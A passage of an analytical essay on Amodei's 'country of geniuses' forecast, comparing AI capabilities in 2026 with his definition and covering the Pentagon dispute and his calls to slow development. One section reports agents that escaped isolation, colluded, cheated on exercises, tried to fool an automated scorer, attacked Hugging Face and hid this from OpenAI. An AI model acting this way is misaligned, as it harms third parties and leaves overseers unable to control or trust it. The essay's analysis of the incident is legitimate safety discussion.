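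History may be a poor guide if AI can do much of the work of adopting AI. Ding mentions this possibility but gives it little weight. Still, Amodei can't easily dismiss the point about delay, because he relied on it when explaining to Patel why he was not buying more chips. If a food company has to spend months on approvals before its programmers can use Claude, an army is unlikely to be much quicker with weapons.

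It is also unclear whether America could get three years ahead. Amodei described what such a lead could do, but did not claim that America had one. Bauschard imagines an American company releasing the best model in September and a Chinese company releasing a better one in October. Anthropic's scenario of a close race in 2028 suggests that it did not consider a long lead secure.

America's advantage in chips is clearer, and a country of geniuses needs chips as well as a good model. Amodei wrote in January that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. Bauschard cites estimates that America has more than ten times as many datacenters as China, though the counts depend on what is counted as a datacenter. If two countries had equally good models but one could run only a tenth as many copies, it would have 10 million geniuses to the other's 100 million. That would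 be a serious disadvantage, but nothing like swords against rifles, since both sides would know the same things.

The comparison with Marines would therefore apply only if the lead in models grew. Amodei thought it could, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, which would let the leader pull further ahead. He told Patel that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15 to 20%, compared with 5% six months earlier. Patel pointed out that the leading companies kept overtaking each other every few months, which one would not expect if being ahead helped a company extend its lead. Amodei answered that a 5% speed-up had been too small to matter, and that the effect was only beginning to make a difference.

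Trying to widen the lead has its own risks. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. The danger Amodei saw in two evenly matched countries of geniuses would then arrive earlier. ChinAI raises the possibility that export controls push China to build its own advanced chips sooner, which matters more if AI takes ten years to affect national power than if it takes two. Amodei replied, in a footnote to the January essay, that China is determined to build its own chips whatever America does, and that selling it chips in the meantime only gives it a boost.

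### Can a private company own the country?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 raised the question of who should control such a power. In January, Amodei had proposed that democracies use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. A month later, he refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. He said that current AI was too unreliable for robotic weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on February 27.

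Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, used Amodei's comparison between AI and nuclear weapons against him. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), Thompson argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. The more seriously one takes the country of geniuses, the less likely it seems that a state would let a company decide how to use it. Thompson called Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position intolerable.

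Thompson predicts what governments will do, but he does not show that they should have sole control. His argument also applies better to a future monopoly than to February, when OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly after Hegseth's declaration. In June, Amodei answered that soon neither governments nor companies could safely be trusted with AI alone, and that both needed checks on their power. For governments, he proposed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, and an "off switch" that judges or a legal review panel might control. For companies, he proposed outside tests of their most advanced models and a government power to block dangerous ones. He also pointed to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. None of this settles who would prevail if a company and its government disagreed about a lawful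 use.

### Is it advertising?

Quartz called the January essay a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company worrying publicly, and noted that Anthropic released an update to Claude the same day. The timing is weak evidence, because AI companies release updates often. In June, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, Kate Aronoff made a broader case in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*. She did not discuss the phrase, but argued that if only Amodei and his rivals understand the awesome power of their products, only they can know how to regulate them. Aronoff, a climate reporter, was reminded of oil companies that endorsed climate agreements while lobbying against laws they disliked.

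Aronoff conceded that Amodei may believe his warnings, and that AI executives, unlike oil executives, have been among the loudest about the dangers of their products. The image of a country of geniuses does make the product sound valuable, since a company that could build one would be worth trillions. But Amodei's proposals would also let the government block Anthropic's models, which would be an odd request if he only wanted to sell them. His chip proposals suit Anthropic better, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

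In June, Amodei answered people in the industry who had said that AI needed "better marketing", by which they meant more cheerful talk. He said the public was worried because the risks were real. That does not answer Aronoff, who thinks frightening talk is also good for business. In January, Amodei had written that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it spent publicly disagreeing with government policy. He meant that speaking out had not hurt the company, but a critic could cite the same figure as evidence that it had helped.

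## June to December 2026: the definition compared with what AI can do

### Did the date move?

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI was 2026. Four of his forecasts are specific enough to compare with what had happened by December of that year.

| Date of forecast | What Amodei expected | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | As early as 2026, but perhaps much later | 2026 at the earliest |
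| February 2025 | Possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | 2026 to 2027 |
| January 2026 | As little as one or two years away, but perhaps considerably further | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
| June 2026 | Likely, if the scaling trend lasted another year or two | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

In the sixteen months between the Paris statement and Amodei's June essay, the middle of his range moved about a year later, from the start of 2027 to the end. By his estimate, the country of geniuses was therefore only about four months closer than before. But he also went from calling its arrival possible to calling it likely. A person can become more confident of a later date without changing their best guess, and the ranges are too loose to tell whether his changed.

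Amodei's date for the medical benefits has not changed. In 2024 he expected them 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrived, which on his most aggressive timeline meant 2031 to 2036. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) says AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which gives the same range. Either he now expects AI to start this work before it fully meets his definition, or he thinks AI already nearly meets it.

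### Theorems, software and novels

Amodei's standard for intelligence, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, includes being able to prove unsolved theorems. AI can now do this. In November 2026, it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, an algebraic relative of the more famous P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are identical except that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. The subtractions make possible a shortcut for computing the determinant of a large grid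 quickly. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in computational complexity "for now".

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. That share is relevant to LeCun's comparison of AI reasoning to random search, because a random search can find a counterexample much more easily than a general proof.

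In programming, the evidence is strong but less dramatic. Axios reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its models. That share is weak evidence about the hardest code, though. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has better evidence. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks.

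The definition also mentions extremely good novels, and no AI-written novel seems to have had a reception like that of the VP ≠ VNP proof. Amodei expressed doubts to Patel about hard-to-check tasks, including writing novels. The nearest evidence comes from other work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

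AI therefore only partly meets Amodei's standard of intelligence. It exceeds the standard in mathematics and is close to it in programming. The failed test designs support Wolf's view that asking good questions is harder for AI than giving good answers, but those designs come from a single task.

### Working alone for days or weeks

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In January, Amodei cited METR's result of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5. By November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

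Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days. Amodei's definition includes tasks that take weeks, and if the doubling continued, models would reach two 40-hour weeks around May 2027, which would fit his dates quite well. But a 50% success rate is low for a system that is supposed to work like a good employee, and the 27-hour result applies to tasks with checkable answers.

AI does less well on ordinary work inside an AI company. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. They therefore failed at slightly more than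 half of real tasks far shorter than 27 hours, perhaps because colleagues describe tasks less exactly than test writers do. AI meets this part of the definition for tasks lasting hours, and for some lasting days.

### Computers, robots and laboratories

The interfaces that Amodei listed, such as a keyboard and internet access, are the easiest part of his definition to meet, and models now have nearly all of them. The definition also requires models to use these interfaces with more skill than the most capable humans, and OpenAI's 46% is not evidence that they do.

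Controlling physical equipment is harder, and AI only partly meets this part of the definition. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is notable for a model that was not built to control robots, and it bears on LeCun's claim that language models cannot plan in the physical world. But a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real machines, and a laboratory could not rely on a technician who failed two attempts in five. Amodei's virtual biologist could work around this by asking people to do physical tasks such as pipetting.

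### Millions of fast copies

Amodei based his speed figure on how fast models could already read and write in 2024, so AI met that requirement from the start. Companies do not publish how many copies they run, but Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI in 2025 suggests that the hardware exists.

An OpenAI experiment gives some idea of what many copies of a model can do when they work separately. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

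The success rate was about 9%, which is extraordinary for research mathematics, though it would be poor for an employee. A company can make good use of this rate because it can try thousands of problems at once and keep the successes. At the same rate, a mathematician who spends a year on each problem would succeed about once every eleven years. This approach works best in mathematics, where a computer can check many of the proofs. In a field where someone has to test every answer in a laboratory, the failures would take far more time and money.

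### A collective in place of a country

Early in the year, cooperation between copies looked like one of the harder requirements. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short commentary on the January essay, listed it as a significant obstacle, along with intelligence and long autonomous work. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents cooperated without anyone asking them to.

OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on a set of cybersecurity exercises and meant to keep them isolated from each other. The agents found a way to exchange messages and organized themselves into teams, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company that Thomas Wolf co-founded. Ajeya Cotra took part in an independent investigation of the incident by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a message board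 where the agents left more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

The agents had already found a general way to get the answers to their exercises by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had done it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. Cotra had mistakenly assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

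Some agents risked failing their own exercise so that the others could learn something, and the rest often pressed them to do it. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested a simpler explanation, that each agent was just trying very hard to complete its task and found communication useful. That explains most of the behavior, but not why some agents gave up their own chance of success. Amodei, citing METR, wrote that the swarm had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective".

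The agents reasoned differently about the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that recognized the attack was outside the scope of its task but decided to continue because its peers were doing it. Another refused to delete anything on Hugging Face's systems, citing ethical risks, but kept using its access. When one agent proposed emailing a real person, a second vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. Only a handful considered telling OpenAI what was happening, and none did.

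This fits poorly with the picture of a country of separate individuals. Among 700 human conspirators, someone would probably have informed on the others. These agents had doubts, which changed details of the plan but never stopped it. Under the definition, copies are supposed to check with people when something is unclear, but the agents sometimes checked with each other instead. The danger from 1,200 agents may be closer to that of one large actor than to that of 1,200 small ones.

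The same tendency could weaken the country as a research workforce, because a million copies that defer to their peers would explore fewer ideas than a million scientists. But Cotra found that these agents were eager to help even when it did nothing for their own task, whereas people in large organizations often hoard information and leave dull work to others. The agents met Amodei's requirement that copies can work together, and were more willing to help than it requires.

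### Where the limits show

In 2024, Amodei expected laws, habits and the speed of the physical world to limit powerful AI heavily at first. Something similar is already happening in software. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

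Both numbers could be right. If coding takes up 36% of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job takes 77% of the original time, so a team can release 30% more. Like Amodei's air force with more pilots than planes, the team is limited by the work that AI hasn't sped up. Another possibility is that much of the extra code was not worth releasing.

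There is even less sign of the country of geniuses in the wider economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building datacenters had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This makes it harder to argue that the country has already arrived unnoticed, but it does not count against the definition, which is about what AI can do. Amodei had also told Patel that revenue might lag behind the geniuses by a year or more.

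Mathematics has few of these limits, since a proof needs no factory or clinical trial, and it has progressed much faster than Amodei's general forecast. By djbinder's count, more famous problems were solved in six months than in the previous 34 years, a rate about 70 times as high. Amodei had predicted a tenfold speed-up for biology. The count exaggerates the difference, because famous open problems are a small part of mathematics and are the ones that people had failed to solve. Even so, the contrast with software releases fits his idea of marginal returns to intelligence.

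### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

In September, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by infecting huge numbers of computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the January essay, he had asked what a country might want, but now he could cite something agents had done. He called them a "swarm", which, unlike "country", doesn't suggest citizens or a government to negotiate with.

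His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. By autumn the effect was much larger than the 15 to 20% he had mentioned to Patel. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speedup.

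Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and AI is best at such tasks.

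Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

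In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation to go with this. Amodei still opposed a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build such AI first. One of his proposals was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself.

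Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to copy the model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to projects such as alignment.

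Amodei called the six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calculated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The two judgments are compatible. Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead, but its research continues during the pause, so the model will start training later with better methods. Investors did not seem worried about the lead. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading.

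The waiting periods would have a larger effect. Lifland estimated that waiting 60 to 90 days, for every improvement in a model from January 2027, would postpone AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, if it kept to them throughout, would postpone it by about four weeks. Häggström (2026) was scathing about Amodei's offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. Both he and Lifland want the industry to stop. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its own delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety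 by January.
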